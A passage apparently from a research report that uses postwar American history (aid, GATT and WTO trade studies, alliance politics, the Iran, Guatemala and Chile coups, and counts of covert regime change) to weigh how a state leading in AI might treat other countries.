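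Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, studied a related American programme that ran from 1952 to 1958. It sent Italian managers to train at American companies and supplied other firms with advanced machines. Giorcelli identified 6,065 eligible firms in five regions and compared those that took part with those excluded by an unexpected budget cut. A simple comparison with other firms would have overstated the programme's benefits, because ambitious firms are more likely to apply for such help. Firms that sent managers did better than the excluded firms for at least fifteen years. Firms that received machines also improved, but their gains levelled off.

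If this holds more widely, the know-how that the United States shared with its allies may have been worth more to them in the long run than much of its other aid. Know-how is also what a country leading in AI might be most reluctant to share, because it can turn a partner into a competitor.

### Whether the trade system raised trade

In 1947 the United States and 22 other governments signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), under which members negotiated lower tariffs. The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over its work in 1995. If these institutions opened world trade, their members should have traded more than similar non-members.

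Andrew Rose found little sign of this in *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?* (2004), which covered 175 countries over about fifty years. He used a gravity equation, so called because it predicts more trade between large economies and less between distant ones. A simplified version is

ln T = a + b·ln(Y₁Y₂) − c·ln D + g·M,

where T is the trade between two countries, Y₁ and Y₂ are the sizes of their economies, D is the distance between them, and M is 1 if both are members and 0 if neither is. If g is 0, membership makes no difference. If g is 0.69, it doubles trade, because e^0.69 is about 2. Rose also controlled for such things as a shared language and colonial ties, and in most versions he found that g was close to zero.

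In *Institutions in International Relations* (2007), Judith Goldstein, Douglas Rivers and Michael Tomz argued that Rose had wrongly counted many countries as outsiders to the GATT. Colonies, newly independent states and provisional members often traded on GATT terms without being formal members. Suppose pairs of countries on GATT terms trade 150 units and other pairs trade 100. If half of the pairs counted as outsiders are really on GATT terms, outsiders appear to trade 125 on average, and the measured gain drops from 50% to 20%. When Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz reclassified these countries, they found that the agreement had raised trade substantially.

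In *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly but Unevenly* (2007), Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei controlled for each country's overall openness in each year and let the effect of membership vary across countries and sectors. They estimated that the WTO system had increased world trade by about 120%, or some $8 trillion in 2000 alone. Nearly all of the increase went to industrial countries, which had bargained actively over tariffs. Most developing countries gained little, and membership did not raise trade in sectors the negotiators had left out.

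The two replies make it hard to maintain that GATT had no effect, but the estimates should be treated with some caution because they range from about zero to 120% depending on the method. The uneven distribution of the gains matters more for this report. American negotiators helped keep farm products and textiles, which poorer countries could sell, largely outside the system. In 1955 the United States obtained a waiver that let it restrict farm imports, and from 1961 it organised quotas on cotton textiles. Poor countries also kept their own tariffs high, as GATT rules allowed, so American protection explains only part of their small gains.

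These studies all compare countries inside and outside the agreement, rather than a world under American leadership and one without it. A group of middle-sized economies might have negotiated a similar agreement, as Snidal's argument about shared leadership suggests.

### Alliances by consent or control

The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad described the American position in Western Europe as an "empire by invitation". His 1986 article of that name showed that European governments had often wanted more American involvement than Washington was ready to offer. They asked for loans and then for a military guarantee, and the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, pressed especially hard for an Atlantic pact. Lundestad argued that the Americans, though they had interests of their own, extended their influence largely with the agreement of the people they influenced, while the Soviet Union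 imposed its control on Eastern Europe.

A government's invitation to the United States is weaker evidence of consent if Washington helped to choose that government, and Washington secretly helped the Christian Democrats in Italy's 1948 election. Governments in weaker countries, including South Vietnam, also invited the Americans in, but this does not prove that their people agreed. A better test is what happens when a government asks the United States to leave.

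In March 1966, President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's integrated military command and gave the allies about a year to remove their troops and headquarters from France. American officials were angry, but President Lyndon Johnson refused to quarrel with de Gaulle in public. The Americans left, NATO moved its headquarters to Belgium, and France remained a member of the alliance. By contrast, when Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance in Eastern Europe, Soviet forces overthrew its government within days.

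The contrast between France and Hungary is probably the best single piece of evidence for the consensual view of NATO. But France was asking for less than Hungary, since it stayed on the Western side. It also had its own nuclear weapons, and the Americans could defend West Germany from bases elsewhere. Using force against France would also have destroyed the alliance Washington was trying to preserve. A United States that needed allies less would lose this last reason for restraint, though it would also have less reason to care about bases in France.

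The United States treated Britain much more harshly over Suez. In late 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, whose president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised the Suez Canal company. President Dwight Eisenhower opposed the attack. Britain was spending its dollar reserves to hold the pound at a fixed exchange rate and needed help from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency. James Boughton, the IMF's historian, recounts in *Northwest of Suez* (2001) that the Americans would not support a British request until London agreed to withdraw. Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November and announced its withdrawal in early December, and the IMF then approved about $1.3 billion. France was less vulnerable to this pressure because it had arranged its own IMF credit before the attack.

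During the Suez crisis, the United States made Britain, a close ally, abandon a war without threatening it militarily. It did so on behalf of Egypt, a much weaker country that was not an ally, and in support of the UN Charter, which is evidence against the claim that Washington always favoured its friends. Washington was also concerned about Arab opinion and the chance that Moscow would exploit the crisis. How the United States applied pressure matters more to allies than why it did so. Britain was vulnerable because it depended on a currency that Washington controlled, and countries that came to depend on American AI systems could be vulnerable in much the same way.

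### How far the rules bound Washington

The United States designed the main postwar institutions so that they could rarely act against it. In the IMF, votes depend largely on a country's financial contribution, and the most important decisions need 85% of them. The United States holds about 16.5%, so the other members cannot change the IMF's rules without its support. As the American share declined, the members raised the required majority from 80% to 85%, which preserved the American veto.

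The United States and the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council can each veto any binding decision, including one about their own use of force. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels against Nicaragua's government and mining the country's harbours. The United States, which had already withdrawn from the case, then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

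A state with a veto is still bound by promises it has already made. The most important economic promise the United States had made was to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, and other countries tied their currencies to the dollar on this basis. As the economist Robert Triffin warned in 1960, the arrangement had a flaw. The world needed more and more dollars for trade, but there was less gold behind each dollar as foreigners held more of them.

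The United States pressed its allies to help keep the dollar exchangeable for gold. In 1967, during talks about the cost of keeping American troops in West Germany, the head of the German central bank promised in writing that the bank would not exchange its dollars for gold. By 1971, foreign governments held far more dollars than the United States could redeem. On 15 August that year, President Richard Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold and put a 10% surcharge on many imports, without first consulting the allies or the IMF. He kept the surcharge until December, when the other industrial countries agreed to raise the value of their currencies against the dollar.

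In Nixon's defence, the promise to exchange dollars for gold was becoming impossible to keep, and keeping it longer would have meant high interest rates and unemployment at home. But a commitment is a weak constraint if a government drops it once keeping it would hurt its own economy. The allies bore part of the cost, since their dollars would no longer buy gold at the old price and their exports became more expensive. They stayed in the alliance anyway, presumably because the Soviet Union was still nearby and they had no better option.

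Some cases point the other way. In December 2003 President George W. Bush lifted tariffs on imported steel after the WTO ruled against them. The ruling mattered largely because another large economy was ready to enforce it: the European Union had prepared retaliatory tariffs on more than $2 billion of American goods. Smaller countries can win a case under the same rules, but the threat of losing access to their markets would put little pressure on the United States. The United States later blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

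On this evidence, the institutions Ikenberry describes restrained the United States most when other powerful states could punish it for breaking the rules. Allies got a hearing and sometimes better terms through these institutions, while Nicaragua won a judgment that nobody could enforce.

### Generosity and the Soviet rival

Patrick Porter argues in his 2018 Cato Institute paper, *A World Imagined*, that the coups, the friendly dictators and the broken rules were part of how the United States ran the liberal order, though the order's admirers remember its achievements and treat these as lapses. He does not deny that American power did some good, but he argues that a hegemon has to bargain with illiberal governments, coerce other states and exempt itself from rules to stay on top, so nobody should expect the benefits without these practices.

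Graham Allison argued in *The Myth of the Liberal Order* (2018) that fear of Soviet communism, much more than any wish to spread liberal values, drove the United States to take on its new role in the world.

Ikenberry answered much of this in advance in *The Myth of Post-Cold War Chaos* (1996). He argued that there were two postwar settlements, the containment of the Soviet Union and a set of economic and political arrangements among the industrial democracies. American planners began designing the second during the war to prevent another depression. The dates support him, since forty-four governments, including the Soviet one, agreed on the IMF and the World Bank at Bretton Woods in 1944. In his later work he accepts that the order involved hierarchy and hypocrisy, but asks readers to compare it with the empires and rival blocs that came before it.

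Porter and Ikenberry are partly writing about different countries. Ikenberry's best evidence concerns Western Europe and Japan, while much of Porter's concerns the states on which Washington imposed its wishes, so both could be right about the countries they know best. They disagree more seriously about whether Washington's conduct toward the two groups depended on each other, and about what would remain of the order without a Soviet threat.

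The aid record offers some evidence on whether the Soviet threat made the United States more generous, but it does not settle the question. In August 1945 President Truman abruptly ended Lend-Lease, the wartime programme that had supplied Britain. That December Washington agreed to lend Britain $3.75 billion at 2% interest, on condition that it soon let foreigners convert their pounds into dollars. Britain did so in July 1947 and ran short of dollars so fast that it had to stop in August. The Marshall Plan offered Britain mostly grants, on much easier conditions. By then the Soviet threat had grown, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the Truman administration found it the most compelling argument to put to Congress. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia shortly before Congress debated the plan.

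That supports Allison at most in part. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the United States had already provided about $11 billion in European relief between the end of the war and mid-1947, when the Cold War had barely begun. This is nearly as much as the whole Marshall Plan, in about half the time. The Soviet threat may therefore explain why Americans kept giving aid after the emergency had passed, and on much easier terms, but not why they gave it in the first place. The easier terms may also reflect the failure of the British loan, which had taught them that hard terms did not work.

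Latin America is a useful comparison because Washington faced little Soviet competition there in the 1940s. At a 1948 conference in Bogotá, the region's governments asked for their own Marshall Plan, and Marshall told them to look mainly to private investment. The region had not suffered Europe's wartime destruction, which was a fair reason to treat it differently. But in 1961, two years after Fidel Castro took power in Cuba, President Kennedy launched the Alliance for Progress, a ten-year aid programme for Latin America. The region had also been poor in 1948, and the biggest change since then was the danger that other countries would follow Cuba.

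Studies of aid's effects cannot show whether American officials acted out of kindness, fear of communism or a desire for customers. The Italian firms Giorcelli studied would have gained just as much from American training whatever the motive. These studies do show that American partnership can be worth a good deal to other countries. To judge whether the United States would offer it again, those countries need to know why it did so before, and officials' private papers are better evidence of that than growth rates.

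## Declassified files on Iran, Guatemala and Chile

American officials argued for the Marshall Plan in public but worked in secret against the governments of Iran, Guatemala and Chile. Their reasons for the secret operations came out slowly, through three kinds of record. The State Department publishes diplomatic papers in the series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The CIA commissioned secret histories of its own operations and later released parts of them. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and issued a report on Chile.

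### Iran, 1953

Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in the spring of 1951, and Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had put the law before parliament, became prime minister. The British government, which owned most of the company, responded with an embargo and threats of military action, and Iran's oil exports nearly stopped.

In *The Central Intelligence Agency and the Fall of Iranian Prime Minister*, the CIA staff historian Koch (1998) traced American policy in the Gulf to oil and to the fear that political instability might cut the West off from it. CIA analysts estimated in 1951 that losing all Middle Eastern oil would force the non-Soviet world to cut its consumption by a tenth at once. The United States produced enough oil for itself at the time, but its European allies did not. Iran also bordered the Soviet Union and had an active communist party, the Tudeh.

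Historians disagree about whether concern over oil or communism led to the coup. *The Collapse Narrative* (2019) argues that the two concerns had merged, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real motive. Officials believed that Iran could not survive without selling oil, that Mosaddegh would never make a deal that let it do so, and that the communists would take over when the economy failed.

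Officials held this belief on thin evidence. In April 1950 the head of the CIA told the secretary of state that the agency did not know enough about Iran to write reliable estimates. *History Meets Politics* (Byrne, 2017), a summary of a workshop on the Iran volume that the State Department released that year, reports that in later estimates the agency's analysts generally thought Mosaddegh's government could cope. Allen Dulles, who became CIA director under President Eisenhower, and Kermit Roosevelt, who ran the agency's Near Eastern operations, were more alarmed and wanted the United States to act.

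According to Gasiorowski's *New Details on the 1953 Coup in Iran*, Dulles was already recommending Mosaddegh's overthrow barely two weeks after the prime minister took office. President Truman and his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, refused. According to the National Security Archive's *1953 Iran Coup* (2017), British intelligence officers proposed the overthrow to the CIA in late 1952, and the State Department also turned down a British approach, partly because it still hoped for an oil agreement.

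Eisenhower became president in January 1953. At a National Security Council meeting on 4 March, he still said he would like to send Iran $100 million. By 2 April, on Gasiorowski's reading of the files, the administration had decided to prepare a coup. The change of president was only part of the reason, since Mosaddegh's position had weakened in the meantime and the oil talks had failed. But Truman had faced the same prime minister and dispute for nearly two years without approving a coup. This is an example of the type shift problem, in which a state's aims change with its leaders.

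Nobody has found a written approval from Eisenhower. According to Koch's history for the CIA, the president stayed away from formal meetings about the plan and gave his orders orally. On 25 June his senior advisers met at the State Department to hear Roosevelt present the plan. Dulles and the under secretary of state strongly supported it, and the others agreed with less enthusiasm. The CIA had no duty to tell Congress.

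The Americans and British planned to replace Mosaddegh with a retired general, Fazlollah Zahedi. They spread propaganda against Mosaddegh, and Eisenhower publicly refused him further aid. They also needed the young shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, to sign decrees dismissing Mosaddegh and appointing Zahedi. The shah hesitated for weeks. His twin sister could not persuade him, and he signed only on 13 August, after further pressure from the plotters.

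Two nights later an officer took the decrees to Mosaddegh's house with two truckloads of soldiers, but troops loyal to Mosaddegh arrested the officer. The shah fled to Baghdad and then Rome. CIA analysts, who did not know that their agency was involved, wrote that Mosaddegh was in control and that his opponents had lost their resolve. On 18 August headquarters cabled that "Operations against Mossadegh should be discontinued", according to Foreign Policy's *64 Years Later, CIA Finally Releases Details of Iranian Coup*.

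Roosevelt carried on, publicising the shah's decrees so that Iranians, especially army officers, would see Mosaddegh as the one breaking the law. On the morning of 19 August, a crowd led by athletes and weightlifters formed in Tehran and marched on the prime minister's house. Soldiers joined it and captured the radio station. Mosaddegh escaped over his garden wall and later surrendered. The Roosevelt Institute for American Studies gives an estimate of 300 dead.

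The extent of the CIA's role in Mosaddegh's fall is still disputed. Darioush Bayandor, a former Iranian diplomat, argued in *Iran and the CIA* (2010) that the American plot ended when the coup attempt of 15 August failed, and that Iranians, especially senior clerics who feared the communists, brought Mosaddegh down four days later. Ray Takeyh made a similar case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2014, arguing that Mosaddegh would have fallen whatever the Americans did. By August 1953 Mosaddegh had lost the support of many clerics, merchants and officers. He had also dissolved parliament after a referendum without a secret ballot, in which he claimed over 99% of the vote.

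The cable of 18 August fits this view, because an agency about to win would hardly have ordered its people to stop, but it is evidence only of what headquarters expected, not of what Roosevelt's team was doing in Tehran. Gasiorowski thinks the files clearly show that the CIA played a crucial part, though he concedes that they do not establish who organized the crowds or why Mosaddegh's supporters failed to come out against them. Koch, writing for the CIA, judged that the Rashidian brothers, two of the plot's Iranian agents, were "almost certainly" responsible for the athletes in the crowd, where he also saw the clergy's influence.

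Even if Bayandor is right about the crowds, they formed in a crisis that the plot had created. Foreign agents had spent weeks getting signatures from the reluctant shah, and as a result he had fled and two men claimed to be prime minister. Mosaddegh might have fallen later, perhaps through a vote in a new parliament. The dispute matters less for forecasting American conduct than for Iranian history, because Washington intended to overthrow Mosaddegh whether or not its agents were necessary.

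The United States had set aside $45 million in emergency aid for the new government before the coup and paid it within weeks afterward. The CIA then helped Zahedi manipulate the 1954 parliamentary elections and began to build a secret police force, which became the feared SAVAK. American companies, which had previously held no stake in Iranian oil, received 40% of a new consortium, although the State Department had to press some of them to take part. The shah ruled as a dictator until the 1979 revolution brought a hostile government to power. Two days after the coup, Henry Byroade, a senior State Department official, had warned that there was "no cause for jubilation". He expected that any Iranian leader who wanted to survive would be a nationalist.

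### Guatemala, 1954

Jacobo Arbenz won Guatemala's presidential election in 1950 with about 65% of the vote. His 1952 land reform took uncultivated land from large estates and gave it to roughly 100,000 poor families. The government paid owners in bonds, at the value they had declared for tax. The American-owned United Fruit Company, the country's largest landowner, lost about 400,000 acres. It had declared a very low value, so Guatemala offered little. The State Department demanded nearly $16 million for part of the land, more than ten times what Guatemala offered.

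Allen Dulles and his brother John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had both worked for a law firm that represented the company. But John Foster denied that the land was the issue. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) quotes him as saying, weeks before the coup, that the problem of communist infiltration would remain even if Guatemala "gave a gold piece for every banana".

Historians with access to the papers mostly agree that the United Fruit Company was not the main reason the United States helped overthrow Jacobo Arbenz. Richard Immerman, in *The CIA in Guatemala* (1982), argued that Cold War thinking led American officials to mistake a nationalist reformer for a communist. The company's lobbyists encouraged that mistake but did not need to create it. Piero Gleijeses interviewed Arbenz's widow and leading Guatemalan communists for *Shattered Hope* (1991) and found that the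 fear of communism had more basis than Immerman allowed. Communists were Arbenz's closest advisers and helped write the land reform, but they held only four of the 56 seats in Congress and no cabinet post.

Nick Cullather, whom the CIA hired in the 1990s to write its secret history of the operation, also concluded that officials saw the damage to American business as a small part of a larger danger. The Justice Department's antitrust suit against United Fruit, filed within a week of Arbenz's resignation, is some evidence for this. The company eventually had to give up part of its business.

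Even if officials acted out of fear of communism, their motive was not wholly defensive. Gleijeses quotes a State Department official who worried that Guatemala's land reform would appeal to peasants in neighbouring countries, where conditions were similar. By this reasoning, a reform's success could make it dangerous. Company interests also influenced how officials identified communism, since they counted hostility to American firms as one sign of it.

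In December 1952 Guatemala's ambassador, Guillermo Toriello, warned Acheson not to be taken in by the opposition's denunciations and called anticommunism a cloak for people who would never accept the government, according to a note in the State Department's *Guatemala, 1952–1954*. By then Truman had approved a plan to send arms to Colonel Carlos Castillo Armas, a Guatemalan exile, then cancelled it when word leaked. Eisenhower's administration authorised a new operation in August 1953, about a week before Mosaddegh fell, with a budget of around $3 million. Success in Iran must have encouraged the planners.

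At a conference in Caracas in March 1954, John Foster Dulles pressed Latin American governments to adopt a resolution against communist control of any state in the hemisphere. It passed by 17 votes to 1, with Guatemala opposed. From 1 May the CIA broadcast radio programmes into Guatemala, posing as rebels inside the country. The agency also drew up lists of Guatemalans to assassinate, though researchers have found no sign that anyone acted on them. Washington had long refused to sell arms to Guatemala, so Arbenz bought some from Czechoslovakia. When the arms arrived by ship in May, American officials presented them as proof of a Soviet plot.

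Castillo Armas crossed the border from Honduras on 18 June with about 480 men. They fought badly, and at Gualán some thirty government soldiers defeated 122 of them. A few CIA aircraft bombed and strafed towns, and Eisenhower agreed to replace two that were lost. But the Guatemalan army, which had several thousand soldiers, stopped fighting, and its officers told Arbenz to resign, which he did on 27 June.

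The officers did not fear Castillo Armas himself, but they expected American marines to invade if they defeated him, and the propaganda and bombing made an invasion seem more likely. This supports Monteiro's point that a very strong state can often get its way by threats. Of the three cases, Guatemala also gives the clearest evidence that the United States caused a government's fall. Arbenz had enemies at home, but none was about to remove him in 1954, and the invaders would have had no money or aircraft without the CIA.

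After the coup, CIA officers searched the papers that Arbenz's government and the communist party had left behind for proof that Moscow had been in charge, and found very little. Castillo Armas reversed the land reform and took the vote away from illiterate people, who were most of the electorate. A guard shot him dead in 1957. A civil war began in 1960 and lasted 36 years. A UN-backed truth commission estimated that over 200,000 people had died or disappeared, most of them at the hands of the army and its allies. The coup was only one cause of the war, but it ended the reforms that might have averted it.

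### Chile, 1970–1973

Salvador Allende was a Socialist who led a coalition that included Chile's Communist Party. He lost his third presidential race in 1964, when the CIA secretly paid more than half of the winner Eduardo Frei's campaign costs, as the Church Committee's *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975) established. In September 1970 Allende came first with about 36% of the vote. Since no candidate had a majority, Congress had to choose between the top two on 24 October, and it customarily chose the one with more votes.

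Within days of the election, American analysts concluded that the United States had no vital national interests in Chile and that an Allende government would not significantly alter the world's military balance. They expected a psychological setback and some strain on relations in the Americas.

President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, were much more alarmed. In a memorandum of 5 November, Kissinger told Nixon that a successful elected Marxist government would set a precedent for other countries, and he named Italy. His concern about Italy connects American conduct toward allies with American conduct toward weaker states. Washington could not openly stop Italians from electing communists without harming the alliance, but it could try to make Chile a discouraging example.

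American companies had interests in Chile, chiefly copper mines and the telephone system. The telephone company ITT offered the CIA $1 million to use against Allende. The agency declined the money but advised ITT on how to pass funds to his conservative opponent. The companies probably had less influence on the main decision than they wanted, because Kissinger's argument about precedent did not depend on the mines. Chile's Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the big copper mines in 1971, so a government of Allende's opponents might well have done the same.

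On 15 September 1970 Nixon ordered the CIA to prevent Allende from taking office. The agency's director, Richard Helms, wrote down that $10 million was available and that the CIA should "make the economy scream". The effort had two tracks. Under Track I, officials tried to get Chile's Congress to choose the runner-up, who would resign so that Frei could run again. They approved $250,000 to influence members of Congress but never spent it. Under Track II, the CIA looked for Chilean officers willing to stage a coup. Nixon told the agency to keep Track II secret from the State Department, the Defense Department and the American ambassador in Santiago.

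General René Schneider, the head of the Chilean army, stood in the way because he insisted that soldiers obey the constitution. The CIA encouraged two groups of plotters who wanted to kidnap him, and on 22 October it delivered three submachine guns to one of them. Hours later, members of the other group, which the CIA had been in contact with earlier, shot him while trying to kidnap him, and he died three days later. The Church Committee did not find that the CIA had wanted Schneider killed, and it thought the killers had probably not used the agency's guns. The killing rallied Chileans behind the constitution, and Congress elected Allende by a large majority.

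Once Allende was in office, Washington cut off most official money. American aid to Chile fell from $35 million in 1969 to $1.5 million in 1971, and new credits from the government's Export-Import Bank fell from $29 million to nothing. Lending by the Inter-American Development Bank, where the United States had great influence, fell from $46 million in 1970 to $2 million in 1972. Some of this would have happened anyway, since Chile was a worsening credit risk and stopped paying much of its debt. American military aid continued, which kept up relations with the Chilean armed forces, the one institution that could remove Allende.

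The CIA secretly spent about $8 million in Chile between the 1970 election and the 1973 coup. Most of it went to opposition parties, and more than $1.5 million went to *El Mercurio*, the largest opposition newspaper. Officials justified the payments as preserving a democratic opposition under a hostile government. Allende's government did put financial pressure on the opposition press, but *El Mercurio* also campaigned for his removal.

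The Chilean armed forces attacked the presidential palace on 11 September 1973, and Allende killed himself as soldiers entered. The Church Committee found no evidence that the United States had taken a direct part in the coup. The CIA had sources among the plotters and knew that a coup was coming. The committee thought that Washington's attitude, and its record in 1970, had probably led the officers to think it would not object.

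*Coverup in The Senate* (1975), an editorial in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, attacked this finding as a set of half-truths and omissions. It argued that the committee's own evidence of money and economic pressure showed that the United States was largely responsible for the coup. A telephone transcript that became public in 2004 gives some support to both views. Five days after the coup, Kissinger told Nixon, "We didn't do it. I mean we helped them."

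Judging how much the United States contributed to the 1973 coup would require knowing how Chile would have fared without American pressure. By 1973 inflation was running at several hundred per cent a year, mainly because the government had raised wages and printed money while holding down prices. Truck owners and shopkeepers had gone on strike, and a majority of the lower house had accused Allende of breaking the constitution. American policy worsened the shortage of foreign currency and helped the opposition hold out. It may have led the army to settle a crisis that Chileans could have settled at the next election, but the files cannot establish that. The case against the United States is much stronger for 1970, when it tried to bring about a coup and failed.

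General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship lasted until 1990. Official Chilean commissions later counted more than 3,000 people dead or missing and tens of thousands of torture victims. The United States resumed economic aid soon after Pinochet took power, and the CIA worked with his secret police even though it knew about the abuses.

### What the three cases had in common

All three governments had come to power by constitutional means. Iran's parliament had nominated Mosaddegh before the shah appointed him, Guatemalans had elected Arbenz, and Chile's Congress had chosen Allende. Mosaddegh and Allende later stretched or broke constitutional rules, as defenders of American policy point out, but this cannot have been the reason for acting against them. Within two weeks of Mosaddegh's appointment, Allen Dulles wanted him gone, and Nixon gave his order before Allende took office. The United States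 also did not insist on constitutional successors, and it gave all three new governments money while they suppressed their opponents.

The three countries were also too weak to hurt the United States, and the Soviet Union did little for them. Iran's Tudeh party, which took direction from Moscow, stayed passive during the coup on 19 August 1953. Guatemala got one shipload of mostly obsolete weapons and had to pay for it. Moscow gave Allende some credit, but far less than he asked for. Monteiro's argument that a rival superpower protected weak states during the Cold War holds for Cuba after 1962, but in these three cases the rivalry made things worse, because it gave Washington a reason to fear small countries that Moscow did not protect.

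American officials acted on predictions of what the three governments might become. Their own analysts thought that Mosaddegh could manage and that Chile was not vital to American interests, and nobody had good evidence that Moscow controlled Arbenz. A prediction that a government will turn communist is nearly impossible to refute once a coup has removed that government, so the officials who made it can go on believing it.

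In 1954 the United States was far richer than the Soviet Union and far ahead of it in nuclear weapons, but it still treated Guatemala, a country of about three million people, as a danger. A government that felt secure would have had little reason to worry about Guatemalan land reform or Iranian bankruptcy. American officials considered the balance of power, but they also worried about credibility and the example small countries might set. A large lead in AI would not necessarily end those worries, so the United States might not leave small countries alone more often.

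US officials hid these operations from Americans more successfully than from the people directly affected. Mosaddegh's government announced on the radio on 16 August 1953 that it had foiled a coup, and Arbenz's government published captured evidence of the plot against it in January 1954. The State Department's documentary volumes on the period, published in 1983 and 1989, left out the CIA's role in Guatemala and Iran. The State Department's *Preface* to a later Iran volume acknowledges that the Iran omission caused such an outcry that Congress passed a law in 1991 requiring the series to be thorough and accurate. That volume appeared in 2017, 64 years after the coup. On Chile, Kissinger and senior CIA officials told Congress there had been no covert effort against Allende, but a later CIA director, William Colby, contradicted them in secret testimony in 1974, according to Progreso Weekly's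 *The CIA-in-Chile scandal at 50*.

This secrecy fits poorly with Ikenberry's theory. He argues that other countries can trust a powerful democracy more than a dictatorship because they can watch its debates and appeal to its voters, but in these cases they had no debate to watch. The secrecy does suggest that officials expected many Americans to object. If so, public opinion does constrain officials when the public knows what they are doing. After the Chile revelations, Congress required presidents to formally approve covert action and to report it. Technology that let a few officials do more without colleagues or the public knowing would weaken the constraint of public opinion.

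### What the files leave out

The CIA destroyed most of its operational files on the Iranian coup in 1962, during what Koch describes as a routine clearing of office space. The State Department destroyed three quarters of its Iran office's relevant records. When historians assembled the 2017 volume, reviewers withheld ten documents entirely and cut a paragraph or more from 38 others. Britain has kept its files closed. The available records are good evidence of the policy debate but poor evidence of what agents did in the streets of Tehran. They also contain more about officials who wrote memoranda than about a president who gave his instructions orally.

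The public record on Chile was selected differently. The Church Committee held only one public hearing on a covert action, and its chairman explained in *Hearing Held Before Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations* that it chose Chile because the case illustrated the full range of methods. A case that includes every method is useful for teaching but probably not typical. The committee wrote four other case histories, on the Congo, Indonesia, Laos and a country whose name is still secret, and they stayed classified, according to the National Security Archive (2025).

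Iran, Guatemala and Chile are famous because the operations there were large, governments fell, and someone disclosed what had happened. Smaller operations, and those that left no angry witnesses, are less likely to have produced a Senate report or a thousand-page volume. Relying on these three cases would therefore understate how often Washington interfered. It would also exaggerate how readily Washington did so, because it leaves out the countries where Washington considered interfering and decided against it.

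In Bolivia, one of those countries, a revolution brought a nationalist party to power in 1952. It took over the largest tin mines and, much as Arbenz did, broke up big estates. Some American officials suspected communist influence, but the Eisenhower administration decided the new leaders were nationalists it could work with, and sent them food and money. American firms had less at stake in Bolivia than in Guatemala, and Bolivia's leaders took care to reassure Washington about communism. So the same officials, in the same years, could tolerate radical reform in a weak state if its government deferred to them on the Cold War.

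## Counts of covert and electoral interventions

Between 1963 and 1966, and again in 1971, the United States secretly tried to decide who governed Bolivia. Both times, the side it backed took power. O'Rourke (2018), in *Covert Regime Change*, lists both among the 64 covert attempts she found for the Cold War.

A case study can make the United States look patient or aggressive depending on the last year it covers. A full count is less sensitive to such choices, and it can show which kinds of country the United States interfered in and how often it achieved its aims.

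### How researchers build the counts

O'Rourke, a political scientist at Boston College, counted U.S. attempts to replace foreign governments by assassination, coup, election interference or aid to dissidents. She searched declassified files, congressional inquiries and press reports, and officially requested more documents. For each attempt she recorded the country, the years, whether the United States acted openly or secretly, and whether the side it backed took power.

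O'Rourke's list has 45 more covert attempts than the largest earlier academic list, so earlier researchers had found fewer than a third of the cases now known. Others probably remain hidden. She also reports that most of the operations did not stay secret, but a list of known operations would show this almost regardless of how many others stayed secret. The success rate is uncertain too, because the list would omit successful payments to politicians that never leaked and small plots that came to nothing.

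The totals also depend on what counts as one case. O'Rourke lists six Soviet republics separately. If they counted as one country, the number of covert attempts would fall from 64 to 59 and the success rate would rise from 39% to 42%. Chile from 1962 to 1973 is a single successful entry, although those years include an election that Washington helped its candidate win, a failed attempt to keep Allende out of office, and a coup in which the Church Committee found no direct American involvement. Someone with stricter rules might count the election as a success and the attempt to stop Allende as a failure, and leave out the coup.

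### What O'Rourke found

Between 1947 and 1989, the United States made 64 covert attempts at regime change and six open ones. The side it backed took power in 25 of the covert attempts, or 39%. O'Rourke sorts the attempts by purpose. Offensive operations aimed to overthrow a military rival or break up its alliance. Preventive operations aimed to stop a state from becoming a threat later, for example by joining the Soviet side. Hegemonic operations aimed to keep countries in the Americas subordinate to the United States.

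| Purpose | Covert attempts | Successes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 23 | 3 | Albania, Ukraine, Cuba after 1961, Afghanistan |
| Preventive | 24 | 12 | Iran, Italy, Indonesia, Angola |
| Hegemonic | 17 | 10 | Guatemala, Brazil, Chile, Haiti |

These figures leave out two plans, against Syria in the 1950s and Grenada in 1979, that Washington dropped before carrying them out.

The first 18 offensive operations all failed, and the three successes came at the end of the 1980s or just after, when Soviet power was collapsing. Elsewhere, the United States succeeded in 22 of 41 attempts (54%). Moscow evidently protected the countries under its direct control, as Monteiro's argument about superpower patrons would suggest, but not many others. The overall success rate of 39% is a poor guide to what a much stronger United States could do, because over a third of the attempts were against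 a superpower or its allies.

Covert operations were most likely to succeed against weak states that were both democratic and allied with the United States. One plausible reason is that outsiders can give money to parties and newspapers in an open political system, and American officials already knew many of the politicians and officers in friendly countries. "Allied" is used broadly here, but even if it covers only states the United States seriously planned to fight alongside, the list has at least nine such entries: France, Japan, Portugal, Thailand, the Philippines and, twice each, Italy and South Vietnam.

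All but the operation in Thailand count as successes. In France, Italy and Japan, friendly parties already held office when the operations began, so success meant that they stayed in office. O'Rourke thinks these operations worked because the politicians were popular in their own right and their countries had good reasons to side with Washington anyway. The main risk for these three countries was secret American money in their politics. Alliance gave less protection to South Vietnam, a much weaker country that relied on American aid. Washington backed the coup that overthrew its president, Ngo Dinh Diem, in 1963.

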